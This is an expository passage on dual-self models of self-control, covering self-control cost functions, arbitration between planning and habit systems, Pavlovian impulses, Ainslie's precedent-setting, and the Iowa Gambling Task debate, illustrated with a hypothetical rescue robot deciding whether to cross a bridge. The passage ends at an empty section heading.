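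Choices about which options to have are more informative. With h at 0.5, crossing is worth 6.5 to the first robot after subtracting 3.5 for self-control. If rubble blocks the way back, crossing is worth the full 10, because the robot no longer has a stronger pull to resist. It gains 3.5 from losing an option it was not going to take, so if it could plan ahead, it might block the road itself. The second robot gains nothing, since its best available score is 10.5 either way. People sometimes restrict themselves like this. Some smokers buy cigarettes by the pack even though cartons are much cheaper per cigarette, apparently to keep fewer in the house.

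However, an agent with only one system could also pay to avoid temptation. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer derived an expression of the same form as the one above from assumptions about a single decision-maker, who has preferences over sets of options as well as over the options themselves. The smoker's behaviour is evidence that temptation makes the smoker worse off, but it doesn't show whether the smoker has one system or two.

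Fudenberg and Levine also prove, more generally, that the outcomes of the game are the solutions to an ordinary problem with one decision-maker, who maximises the sum over time of utility minus the cost of self-control. This is because the short-run self always does what it prefers, and the long-run self can bring about any action by changing those preferences, subject to the cost of self-control. The equivalence also holds when that cost is not proportional. Fudenberg and Levine count it as an advantage, because a problem with one decision-maker is much easier to solve than a game between selves. They accept that the agent could equally be described as a single self containing two interacting subsystems.

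### When the cost rises faster than the pull

If h is fixed, resisting twice the pull costs twice as much. Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, argue that it usually costs more than twice as much. A cost that rises this way is convex. Switching to a convex cost can change the robot's choices even if the planner's values and the fear ratings stay the same.

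Suppose the cost is 0.2 times the square of the expected pull forgone. The robot must now submit its choice to a control room, which approves it with probability p and otherwise sends the robot to another site. If the control room cancels the choice, the result is the same whether the robot chose to cross or turn back. Crossing is worth 6 more to the planner than turning back, so the expected gain from choosing to cross is 6p. The expected pull forgone is 7p.

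If p is 1, the gain is 6 and the cost is 0.2 × 7² = 9.8, so the robot gives in and turns back. If p is 0.5, the gain is 3 and the cost is only 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.45, so the robot resists and chooses to cross. Halving the probability halves the gain but divides the cost by four. The robot chooses to cross whenever p is below about 0.61.

This reversal violates the independence axiom, one of the assumptions of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. According to the axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a lottery that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to one that gives B with the same probability, and otherwise C. The chance of C is the same in both lotteries, so it gives no reason to reverse the preference. The robot prefers turning back to crossing when its choice is certain to take effect, but prefers crossing when there is an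 even chance that it will go to another site instead.

An agent that follows expected utility theory cannot do this, because it gives each outcome a fixed value and multiplies that value by the outcome's probability. Lowering p shrinks the difference between crossing and turning back but cannot change its sign. With a proportional cost, the robot compares 6p with 7hp, and p cancels out. The squared cost breaks this pattern because it is a function of an expected value, not an expected value itself. No set of fixed values for the outcomes can reproduce the robot's choices, so an observer could rule out the single objective U + hM, but not a single process that calculates the whole formula, including the square.

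An awkward consequence for a builder is that the robot can reverse its decision without learning anything new about the bridge. It submits "cross" while there is an even chance of cancellation. If the control room approves and the software then lets the robot reconsider, p has become 1 and the robot turns back.

A convex cost also makes the robot's choice depend on options it does not take. Suppose it can cross at a crawl, which is slower but less frightening, with a planner value of 8 and a fear rating of 4. The scores below use the same squared cost and assume that every choice is certain to take effect.

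| Action | Planner's value | Fear rating | Score if the way back is blocked | Score if the way back is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at full speed | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Cross at a crawl | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Turn back | 4 | 8 | not available | 4 |

The robot crosses at full speed when the way back is blocked. Once someone clears the rubble, it crosses at a crawl, even though it never turns back. The option to retreat makes full speed harder to sustain, so the robot compromises by crawling. Fudenberg and Levine (2006) discuss a similar case, in which someone picks broccoli over frozen yogurt but picks the yogurt when ice cream is also on offer. Their model allows this if the cost of self-control is convex, but not if it is proportional.

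### What the models explain

The models account for several patterns in human choice that puzzled economists. One is that people are less impatient when both rewards are far away. In an experiment by Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% of participants preferred the equivalent of about $175 now to $192 in four weeks. When the delays were 26 and 30 weeks, only 37% chose the earlier sum. In the dual-self model, the short-run self exists only in the present and gains nothing from either delayed sum, so choosing the later one requires no self-control. A proportional cost of self-control is enough to explain this pattern.

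In the same experiment, when each sum had only a 50% chance of being paid, the share choosing immediate money fell from 82% to 39%. The robot's choices show the same pattern, which the model reproduces only with a convex cost. Fudenberg and Levine published the model before they learned of the data, so they did not build it to fit this result.

Choices about risk show a similar reversal. In an experiment by Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp with 221 participants, 58% preferred a certain €9 to an 80% chance of €12. When both chances were a tenth as large, only 22% preferred a 10% chance of €9 to an 8% chance of €12. Expected utility theory requires the same choice in both cases. On the dual-self account, the short-run self prefers the safer prize, and a near-certain prize is a strong temptation. When both chances are small, the temptation is much weaker, so the long-run self needs less self-control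 to resist it.

In Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model, the cost of self-control can reduce saving. A consumer with all their wealth at hand saves a fraction δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of it each period, where the discount factor δ is the weight the long-run self gives to the next period relative to the present one, and γ is the cost of self-control. If δ is 0.9 and self-control has no cost, the consumer saves 90%. If γ is 1, the consumer saves about 82%, because saving more would require more self-control. A consumer who keeps the money in a bank chooses how much cash to withdraw at a time when there is nothing to spend it on, and so saves the full 90%.

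This version also addresses a paradox that Matthew Rabin described in 2000. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. According to the standard theory, a cautious person who refused this bet at every level of lifetime wealth below $350,000 would, with $340,000, also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670, which is absurd. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, people spend a small windfall at once, so they judge small bets against the cash in their pockets. They save most of a large windfall, so they judge large bets against their wealth. Someone with $300 in cash and $300,000 in wealth can therefore sensibly refuse the first bet and accept the second.

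These successes are weaker evidence for two systems than they may seem. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that each fact has several competing explanations, and they defend their model mainly on the grounds that it fits many facts with one set of parameters. Yoram Halevy explained the Keren and Roelofsma data with a single self who takes into account that something may prevent the later reward from arriving. The combined effects of delay and risk also may not be robust, since Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman did not find them in a very small sample.

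### Sensitivity to timing

In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that their own model's predictions depend too much on where it divides time into periods. A commitment made in the same period as the temptation has no value, while one made a period earlier can be very valuable, whether a period lasts a second or a month. Adding periods in which the agent has nothing to decide can also change what it does later.

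The rate at which people discount delayed money keeps falling as the delay grows, with no sharp boundary between the short run and the long run. Joel Myerson and Leonard Green asked participants how much money now would be as good as $1,000 after various delays. The interest rates implied by the answers fell from 132% for the first week or so to 41% between one and six months, and to under 7% between ten and twenty-five years. If each short-run self lived for exactly one period, the rate should drop once, after the first period, and then stay level.

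Convex costs make the problem worse. In the earlier calculation, the robot faced 7 units of pull in one decision. Resisting cost 9.8, more than the gain of 6, so it did not cross the bridge. Suppose an engineer programs it to renew its decision ten times during the crossing, with 0.7 units of pull each time. Each decision then costs 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098, and all ten cost 0.98. The robot now crosses, with the same fear and the same goal, because its software runs in shorter steps.

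Fudenberg and Levine repair the first fault by giving the impulsive self some concern for the future, though it still discounts future utility more steeply than the long-run self. They measure both discount rates in calendar time, so the length of a period no longer matters. The utility lost to self-control now depends on how far an action lowers the best prospects available to the impulsive self, including future ones. Rejecting a temptation an hour away loses less utility than rejecting one a minute away, and the loss changes smoothly in between. The model's implied interest rate falls gradually with delay, as it did in Myerson and Green's data.

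The revised model offers an explanation for Ainslie's observation that people keep their resolve by linking one choice to many later ones. Refusing a whole series of temptations in a single decision takes less self-control than refusing each one as it arrives, because the impulsive self cares little about distant temptations. The same person, with the same preferences, might therefore be able to give up wine altogether but not to resist an open bottle every night.

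Fudenberg and Levine add a stock of mental resources to their model to fix the problem with convex costs. Self-control uses up this stock, which recovers with time. Ozdenoren and colleagues had already modelled willpower in a similar way. Their agent has a cake to eat over a fixed period. Its willpower drains faster the more it restrains itself, and can also drain faster as the stock runs low. The agent may then eat more as time goes on, because the same restraint becomes harder.

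A builder can apply the idea to the robot by basing the penalty on the total pull it has resisted so far. The first of the ten decisions still adds a penalty of 0.098. The second raises the total pull from 0.7 to 1.4, so it adds 0.2 × (1.4² − 0.7²) = 0.294. The penalties for all ten sum to 9.8, the same as for the single decision, so shortening the software's steps no longer makes the robot more likely to cross. If the total pull fades slowly enough during a rest, two crossings close together will be harder than two on different days.

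Fudenberg and Levine show that an agent with a stock of this kind may do best to resist an unchanging temptation for a while and then give in. A fixed cost cannot produce this behaviour. A robot on a bridge, for example, could turn round halfway.

The agent also needs a record of the stock. A table of outcome values doesn't include how much self-control the robot has used in the past ten minutes, so a builder would have to add that. The record belongs to the process that resists fear, not to the fear component, whose ratings may depend only on current sensor readings. It is hard to learn much more about the stock from choices alone. Fudenberg and Levine prove that a separate stock is never needed to explain a single decision, because some fixed cost function would produce the same choice. The stock can matter over a series of decisions, but it has no natural units, and different assumptions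 about how it drains and what it is worth can lead to identical behaviour.

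## Rules for following or resisting an impulse

The formula for the cost of self-control predicts when an agent will give in to an impulse, but not when it should. A robot with a low h ignores its fear even on a bridge that is about to fall, and one with a high h turns back even from sound bridges. To do better, an arbiter needs a rule for telling which impulses to follow.

### Trusting the more certain system

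One candidate rule comes from research on rats. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever and then go to a food tray to collect a pellet. Later they make the pellets unattractive, for instance by pairing them with illness, and offer the lever again without delivering any food. Rats with moderate training press much less, but rats with extensive training keep pressing even though they no longer want the pellets.

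Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, attribute the difference to two ways of working out what an action is worth. A planning system follows the consequences step by step, from the lever to the pellet, and checks what a pellet is worth now. A caching system stores one number for each action, based on its past results. Looking up this number is quick, but it contains no information about pellets, so it stays the same when pellets become unattractive. It changes only after the rat presses the lever again and gets a bad result.

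Their arbiter works as follows:

1. Each system estimates the value of every action, along with the variance of that estimate, which measures how unsure it is.
2. For each action, the arbiter adopts the estimate with the smaller variance, whether or not it is the higher one.
3. The agent compares the adopted estimates and usually takes the action with the highest.

Uncertainty here means ignorance of an action's value, which is different from risk. If a rat has learned precisely that a lever delivers a reward half the time, it is certain of the value of pressing even though it can't predict the outcome of each press.

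Suppose the rescue robot's planner values crossing the bridge at 10, give or take 4, while its stored average for similar bridges is 3, give or take 1. The arbiter uses the less uncertain estimate, 3. If both systems value turning back at 4, the robot turns back.

The planning system's estimates are more certain early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. A single new fact about the pellets changes its estimate for every action that leads to them, whereas cached values update one step at a time, backward from the food. But each step of planning also adds some error, because a real planner has to leave some possibilities unexplored. After long training, the caching system is therefore more certain about pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while the planning system remains more certain about going to the tray, which is one step away. The planning system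 also remains more certain when the rats have two actions and two foods to learn about, since they have less experience of each. In simulations, the model reproduced this pattern, found in earlier rat experiments, although Daw and colleagues did not try to match the exact rates of pressing.

The overtrained rat also shows how the rule fails. Its cached value is precise but out of date, and the arbiter cannot detect this from the variances. A robot that has crossed a bridge safely a thousand times could make the same mistake after a flood. Its stored average might still be the more certain estimate, even if the planner's map showed that the water had undermined the bridge.

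The rule also doesn't settle conflicts between reason and emotion, because neither of its two systems is an emotion component. Daw and colleagues contrast their account with economic models, including Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's, in which emotional impulses interfere with a rational controller. In their model, both systems pursue the same ends by different methods. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, likewise reject the picture of a devil and an angel on a person's shoulders, and argue that neither system is irrational. An arbiter can compare the accuracy of two estimates only if both are estimates of the same thing. The robot's fear component rates turning back at 8, but that rating doesn't estimate how much turning back would help the rescue, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of the planner's 4.

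### Fixed reactions to reward and threat

Pavlovian responses are closer to what people usually mean by an impulse. They are fixed reactions to signs of reward or threat, such as approaching food or freezing at a danger signal, and they occur whether or not the reactions help the animal. Animals choose instrumental actions for their results, and planning and caching are both ways of choosing them.

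The two kinds of behaviour can conflict. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons begin to peck the key, although the food comes regardless. In a 1969 experiment, David and Harriet Williams withheld the food whenever a pigeon pecked. The pigeons pecked less often but did not stop, so they lost food they would have received by not pecking.

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model this as a competition between two scores. The bird learns that holding still is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. It also learns v, the average amount of food per trial. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the Pavlovian response:

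- Score for holding still: (1 − ω)(1 − v)
- Score for pecking: (1 − ω)(0 − v) + ωv

The last term is a bonus for pecking, regardless of what pecking achieves. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves (1 − ω) − ωv, and the larger this difference is, the more reliably the bird holds still. In the simulations, the bird ends up holding still on about 95% of trials when ω is 0.2, but on slightly less than 40% when ω is 0.8. When ω is two-thirds, it holds still exactly half the time.

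This is a perturbation with an unusual feedback loop. The bird gets food only when it holds still, so the better it gets at this, the larger v becomes. A larger v also increases the bonus for pecking, so the impulse grows as the bird succeeds in resisting it.

Similar conflicts occur in people. *Action versus valence in decision making* describes experiments in which participants learn by trial and error whether to respond to a signal or do nothing. Some do substantially worse than chance when winning a reward requires doing nothing. But with careful instructions and plenty of practice, participants choose correctly more than 95% of the time. Threats can cause the opposite problem. *Reframing dopamine* explains that an animal that has to act quickly to avoid a punishment may freeze at the signal that predicts it.

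Dayan and colleagues regard the Pavlovian system as the counterpart of Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's affective system, but they don't think it needs goals of its own. It can value the same things as the rest of the animal and still have only a few crude actions for obtaining them. They mention Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with dogs that had to run around a fence to reach food. Dogs released far from the fence did so, but dogs released close to it ran straight towards the food and got stuck. An emotion component can therefore override a planner even when both assign the same values to outcomes. For example, if the robot's only response to danger is to reverse, it will do so even when the bridge is collapsing behind it.

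An arbiter could set ω by how reliable the fixed reactions are. Dayan and colleagues expect the default to be high, since evolution has presumably favoured reactions that usually work, and they suggest that experience might adjust it in environments where the reactions do badly. They also predict that Pavlovian responses will interfere less with planning than with cached values, because a planner represents the harm the responses will do, and they leave this prediction for experimenters to test.

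### Deliberating only when it is worth the time

Even if planning can keep fixed reactions in check, an arbiter has reason not to plan every time, because planning takes time and attention that the agent could use for something else. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, call this the opportunity cost of deliberation. They propose that an agent should override an automatic response only when the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds this cost.

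The robot's planner values crossing at 10 because crossing is worth 12 if the bridge holds and −28 if it fails, and the chance of failure is 5% (0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 28 = 10). Suppose a detailed simulation would show for certain whether the bridge will hold. The robot could then cross the sound bridges for 12 and turn back from the unsafe ones for 4, for an average of 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 4 = 11.6. The simulation is therefore worth 1.6 before subtracting the value of the time it takes. If it takes five minutes, and the robot could otherwise do work worth 0.2 per minute, the robot gives up work worth 1 and should run the simulation. On a busier day, when each minute is worth 0.5, it would give up work worth 2.5 and should decide without the simulation.

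An agent rarely knows these figures in advance, so Boureau and colleagues suggest a rough substitute:

net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much the agent's choices affect what happens. One measure is how much better the best action is than a random one. Average reward is the reward the agent usually receives in a given time, and it is a proxy for what the agent gives up by deliberating.

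Boureau and colleagues' account also covers resisting an impulse after the decision has been made. Someone who keeps a hand in icy water for money has to keep suppressing the urge to pull it out, which uses attention that could go elsewhere. If they are right, h in the formula for self-control partly reflects what is lost by diverting that attention, which would explain why h rises when the mind is busy. On this account, self-control might weaken after a demanding task because people revise their estimates of what control requires or achieves, rather than because willpower is a stock that runs out, as Ozdenoren and colleagues assume. Boureau and colleagues admit, however, that they cannot yet say why the estimates should shift in a direction that weakens control.

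Average reward is a poor guide to whether an agent should deliberate when deliberating now would help later, as when a robot that studies one bridge carefully learns something about the next ten. Estimates of controllability can also mislead an agent that carries them over from a situation where they were accurate to one where they are not. For example, animals that have received inescapable electric shocks may later fail to escape shocks that they could, a pattern known as learned helplessness. Stress strains the capacities that people use for planning and for regulating their emotions, so a frightened person may be unable to deliberate even when it would be well worth the time.

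### Treating fear as evidence

A planner that treats fear as evidence can use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the danger. The size of the update depends on how often fear occurs on unsafe bridges compared with safe ones.

If 50 of 1,000 bridges are unsafe and the robot's fear fires on 80% of those, it gives 40 correct alarms. If it also fires on 10% of the 950 safe bridges, it gives 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are then correct, so the chance of failure after an alarm is about 30%. At that risk, crossing has an expected value of about 0.15, compared with 4 for turning back, so the robot should turn back.

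If fear instead fires on 30% of the safe bridges, there are 285 false alarms, and the chance of failure after an alarm is 40/325, or about 12%. Crossing is still worth about 7.1, so the robot should cross despite its fear. Crossing and turning back have equal value when the chance of failure is 20%, so with these numbers the robot should turn back when afraid only if its false-alarm rate is below about 17%.

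| Information the planner uses | Chance of failure | Value of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 5% | 10 | Cross |
| Alarm, with 10% false alarms | 30% | 0.15 | Turn back |
| Alarm, with 30% false alarms | 12% | 7.1 | Cross |
| The same 30% alarm, counted twice | 27% | 1.1 | Turn back, by mistake |

The better alarm raises the robot's average result from 10 to about 10.5 per bridge. The worse one adds nothing, because the planner would cross whether or not it sounds. If the builder wired the worse alarm as an override, the robot would turn back at all 325 alarms and average only 9, which is worse than having no alarm.

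The last row of the table shows what happens when the fear component and the planner read the same sensors. Suppose the planner has already raised its estimate from 5% to 12% because the deck is vibrating, and the same vibration then triggers the fear component. If the planner treats the alarm as independent evidence, it raises the estimate again, to 27%, and turns back from a bridge it should cross. The estimate should have stayed at 12%, because the alarm was bound to follow from a reading the planner already had.

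If the planner already has all the evidence behind the alarm, it can ignore the alarm. The problem is harder when the evidence only partly overlaps, as when the fear component combines the vibration with a memory, unavailable to the planner, of a bridge that gave way last month. The planner then needs to estimate how often the fear component raises an alarm on safe and unsafe bridges that vibrate in the same way, which takes far more data than estimating the overall rates. In Borotschnig's controller, the planner could not even determine how much of the signal was new, because the rest of the system receives a hunch without the episode behind it.

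A signal that works well as an override may also be weak evidence of danger. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* suggests that the relative harm of misses and false alarms over evolutionary history probably determined which cues trigger Pavlovian responses. For the robot, crossing a bridge that fails is 32 worse than turning back, while turning back from a sound bridge is only 8 worse than crossing it. A good override should therefore fire whenever the chance of failure exceeds 20%, even though most of its alarms may be false. A planner that took each alarm to mean "this bridge is unsafe" would count the harm of a collapse twice, once through the alarm's sensitivity and again through the −28 it already assigns to a collapse.

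The robot also has to learn how reliable its fear is. If it turns back at every alarm, it never finds out which bridges would have held, so it never records a false alarm. The builder could solve this by sending someone to inspect a sample of the bridges the robot refused to cross.

### Binding oneself and setting precedents

This approach does little for temptations that contain no news. A dieter's craving for dessert is hardly evidence that dessert will help the diet. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is worse by the person's usual standards, without any new information about its value. He thinks that it comes mainly from the way people and animals discount delayed rewards:

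present value = value if immediate / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. This curve is steep at short delays and shallow at long ones, so a small reward can briefly look better than a large one when the small one is close in time.

An agent that expects an impulse to override its plan can bind itself beforehand. In experiments, animals have pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent them from choosing a small, immediate portion of food over a larger, later one. Similarly, a robot's builder could have it commit to crossing a bridge while it is still at the depot, too far away to detect signs of danger. The risk is that the bridge may really be failing when the robot arrives.

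Ainslie is more interested in how people resist while the temptation is in front of them and they are free to give in. In his account, they treat each choice as a precedent for a whole series. Suppose k is 0.9. A reward of 10 that is 10 days away is worth 1 now, so a person would rather have an immediate reward of 1.5. Now suppose the same choice comes up four times, 10 days apart, and the person has to decide all four at once. The larger rewards are worth 1 + 0.526 + 0.357 + 0.270 = 2.15 and the smaller ones 1.5 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 1.78, so the person prefers to wait every time.

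Bundling doesn't work with exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value each day. If a 10-day delay divides a reward's value by 10, the larger rewards add up to 1.111 and the smaller ones to 1.667. Bundling multiplies both values by the same amount, so the agent still prefers the smaller rewards.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that many more students chose larger, later sums of money when they made five choices at once than when they made them one at a time. The same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats that chose amounts of sugar water for three trials at once. These experiments support the arithmetic, but the experimenters bundled the choices, whereas a person outside the laboratory can always decide to give in today and be patient from next week.

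Ainslie argues that people use their present choice to predict their later ones. A recovering alcoholic who takes one drink has reason to expect more lapses, and if she will lapse anyway, she has little reason to abstain today. A single drink therefore puts all her future sober days at risk. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players are the same person at different times. Each player gains by cheating once, but everyone loses if cheating spreads. Later selves cannot punish an earlier one, but a lapse makes them less confident that holding out is worthwhile.

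Precedents fail when people find loopholes, as when an alcoholic decides that New Year's Eve is an exception, and then that her birthday is too. Ainslie argues that resolve works best where there is a bright line, such as the one between no drinks and one drink. Dieters have no such line, because everyone has to eat. He notes that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, but only about 5% of overweight dieters achieve a lasting weight loss. The comparison is suggestive at best, since hunger and addiction differ in many other ways.

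Ainslie distinguishes resolve from suppression, in which a person blocks a temptation by directing attention elsewhere or avoiding emotional arousal. He considers such tactics rather unstable. According to Massin and Gauchot (2021), he also holds that suppression always takes effort but resolve need not. They reply that all resolve takes effort, and that the apparently effortless cases are habits that earlier acts of resolve established. On their view, a person who hasn't drunk for twenty years is no longer resisting a temptation.

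Effort may also depend on when one resists. *When do we experience effort?* considers the proposal that resisting an influence takes effort only if it affects current behaviour. For example, it takes effort to ignore present hunger, but not the thought of being hungry tomorrow. The paper concludes that the proposal fails as a general account of effort, but the contrast between present and future influences helps to explain why binding oneself beforehand can be easier than resisting an impulse when it comes.

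Habits can also work against an agent. Some psychologists hold that a bad habit is an automatic response rather than a temptation, but *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* argues that the appeal of immediate reward still matters after a habit is well established. If the habit is fully automatic, the agent never compares the two series of rewards, so treating the choice as a precedent cannot help. The agent would have to block the response or avoid its triggers.

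A robot that discounts exponentially would gain nothing from bundling rewards, but it could still use a rule against exceptions. Ainslie's definition of impulsiveness suggests that the robot should keep to its earlier decision unless it has since learned something new. A crack missing from the inspection report would count, but a rise in fear caused only by being closer to the bridge would not. The robot would still have to work out whether an alarm contains new information, which is again the problem of overlapping evidence.

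### Which process chooses the rule?

An agent that can use more than one of these rules needs a way to choose among them. If it deliberates about the choice, another process must determine whether that deliberation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Boureau and colleagues recognise this regress, and their rough formula is partly an attempt to stop it. The agent can keep a running average of its rewards and compare it with an estimate of controllability without first deliberating about whether to do so.

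They also suggest that slower processes may already have settled some of the choices. Evolution could have set the Pavlovian responses, and learning over days or weeks could have set the habits. In a robot, the builder sets them. The regress ends at a process that runs without first evaluating whether it should, just as a thermostat switches on the heating without comparing other uses for the electricity. This makes the arbiter possible to build, but its last step will be wrong in some situations the builder did not foresee.

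Ainslie avoids the regress by doing without a top-level arbiter. He compares the will to the restraint of nuclear-armed countries, which no world government enforces. Each country holds back because it expects that using one nuclear weapon would make further use more likely. He concedes that an observer who knows all of a person's incentives still cannot predict exactly what the person will do, because the choice also depends on whether the person sees it as a precedent or an exception.

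Stopping the regress does not protect the arbiter from the emotions it is supposed to regulate. Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, describe an agent in which motives affect the arbiter by design. They use Clarion, a computer model of the mind in which a metacognitive component determines how far explicit rules or automatic routines control behaviour. (The philosopher Aaron Sloman gives a related job to a self-monitoring layer.) The utility of a given level of explicit control is

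level × (α × value of the goal − c)

where α is the weight on the benefit and c is the cost of explicit control. The value of the goal depends on how strong the agent's drives are and how well the goal would satisfy them. In one simulation α is 1, c is 0.16, and a drive for achievement starts at a strength of 0.7. If the goal satisfies that drive to a degree of 0.9, its value is 0.63 and more explicit control has higher utility. If the drive falls to a quarter of its initial strength or less, the value drops below 0.16, and automatic behaviour has higher utility. The component chooses the level at random, with higher probabilities for levels with higher utility, so a weaker drive makes explicit control less likely but does not rule it out.

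Gomez and Sun used the model to simulate an experiment in which some participants had to ignore distracting words in a video before taking a memory test. Those participants scored slightly lower than the others, 32.9 versus 34.7 on one test and 34.9 versus 38.3 on another. In the model, ignoring the words partly satisfies the drive for achievement, which leaves less reason for explicit control afterwards. This is weak evidence about people, because Gomez and Sun report that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and they made the drive fall faster in the group that had ignored the words. But the simulation shows that a motive can change how an agent decides without adding to the score of any action.

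Fear could influence the robot's arbiter in the same way. If it lowered the estimate of controllability, the robot would skip the simulation and act on its first reaction. If it made the fear component's record look better than it was, the planner would give each alarm too much weight. A builder can reduce the risk by calculating these quantities from logged outcomes that the fear component cannot alter. Fear should still be able to stop the simulation, though, because a robot on a falling bridge needs to move. The builder can look for other connections with Sternberg's method, by turning up the fear component's sensitivity and checking whether the arbiter's reliability estimates change while the bridges and the robot's record stay the same.

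## Evidence from patients, brain imaging and behavioural experiments

An engineer can test whether the rescue robot's fear is separate from its planner by switching off the fear component and seeing what changes. Researchers cannot do this to a person, but strokes, surgery and infections sometimes damage brain areas involved in emotion and spare most other areas. If emotion and reasoning are separate in people, these patients should still reason normally, and their decisions should show how people choose without emotion.

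Most of the research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low down at the front of the brain, near the midline. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) write in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* that patients with damage there feel little compassion, shame or guilt, but keep their general intelligence and capacity for logical reasoning. The damage appears to alter emotion and leave reasoning alone, which would be half of what Sternberg's test of separate change requires. However, many of these patients choose badly between actions that will affect their own lives. Intelligence tests don't measure this kind of choice, which is closer to the planner's job.

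### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio, a neurologist, developed his somatic marker hypothesis to explain these bad choices. A somatic marker is a feeling that a person has learned to associate with the predicted outcome of an option. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) quotes a passage in which Damasio describes a negative marker as an "alarm bell" and a positive one as a "beacon of incentive". People need not be aware of their markers. The hypothesis predicts that people who lack these markers will make worse decisions, even if they understand the situation.

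Damasio's group tested this with a card game. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, choosing each one from any of four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but occasional penalties add up to $1,250 per ten cards, for an average net loss of $250. In the other two, every card pays only $50, but the penalties add up to $250 per ten cards, for an average net gain of $250. Players have to discover the payoffs and penalties as they go, and they don't know when the game will end.

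In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues gave the task to ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and regularly stopped the game to ask what the players knew. The healthy players began to sweat more when about to choose from a bad deck, and began to prefer the good decks, apparently before they could say which decks were good. On average, they expressed a hunch by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. The patients showed no such anticipatory response and kept choosing from the bad decks, several of them even after working out which decks were bad.

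Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original questions were open-ended, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." Maia and McClelland put these questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire about each deck. A student might answer that a deck pays $100 a card, that five cards in ten carry a penalty and that the average penalty is $250. These answers imply an average loss of $25 per card ($100 − 0.5 × $250 = −$25), which is enough information to avoid the deck.

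By the first round of questions, after card 20, most students given the questionnaire could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did, and nearly all who chose well could report facts that would justify the choice. Students who were asked the original questions reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997, so the difference in results probably came from the questions. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 evidence for good choices before any hunch was not statistically significant.

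If players already know which decks are bad, their sweating may be a result of that knowledge. It may instead be a response to how much a deck's results vary. The bad decks in the original game also had the most variable results, and when other researchers changed the game so that the good decks varied most, players sweated more before choosing from the good ones.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis had never required markers to come before conscious knowledge. They said its central claim is that knowledge needs help from an emotional signal to produce good decisions, and they cited the patients who knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway. They also asked why, if sweating comes from knowledge, these patients didn't sweat. Maia and McClelland answered that brain damage could disconnect knowledge from both action and sweating, even if knowledge normally controls both.

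In a rejoinder, Maia and McClelland (2005) reported that at least 80% of their students knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were the good ones, and that the 1997 study had found no statistically significant difference in sweating before that point. They had not measured sweating themselves. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin conductance and asked players questions every ten cards. According to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, these players did well although their sweating did not distinguish good decks from bad ones at any stage. The players typically had partial knowledge from about card 20, but few developed a full understanding. In the *Testing* paper's own experiment, the payoffs changed over time, and several tests also failed to support the hypothesis.

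*Emotion-based learning* argues that Maia and McClelland's numerical questions could not capture players' feelings about the decks, which might also have guided their choices. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the prospect of immediate gains led players to make short-sighted choices, so even healthy players may be less far-sighted than the early studies suggested. A recent review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, says that knowledge, somatic markers and behaviour probably interact and that cognition may have a larger role than researchers first thought.

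Another possible explanation is that the patients have trouble with reversal learning, which means abandoning a choice that used to work. Players have to do this to do well, because the bad $100 decks look better at first. One of them pays out nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players.

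Bechara and colleagues argue that a person needs a "stop" signal to abandon an old choice, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They add that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than other players. Maia and McClelland reply that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, and that damage to the connected part of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. On this account, the stop signal would not have to pass through the body or produce a feeling.

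In a robot, these would be two different faults. Either the robot has lost its fear component, or its fear works but it is too slow to revise its estimate of an action that used to be rewarded, like the overtrained rat in Daw and colleagues' model. The gambling task shows that damage to this part of the brain can leave patients knowing which choice is better but still making the worse one, but it does not show which fault is responsible.

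### Investing without fear

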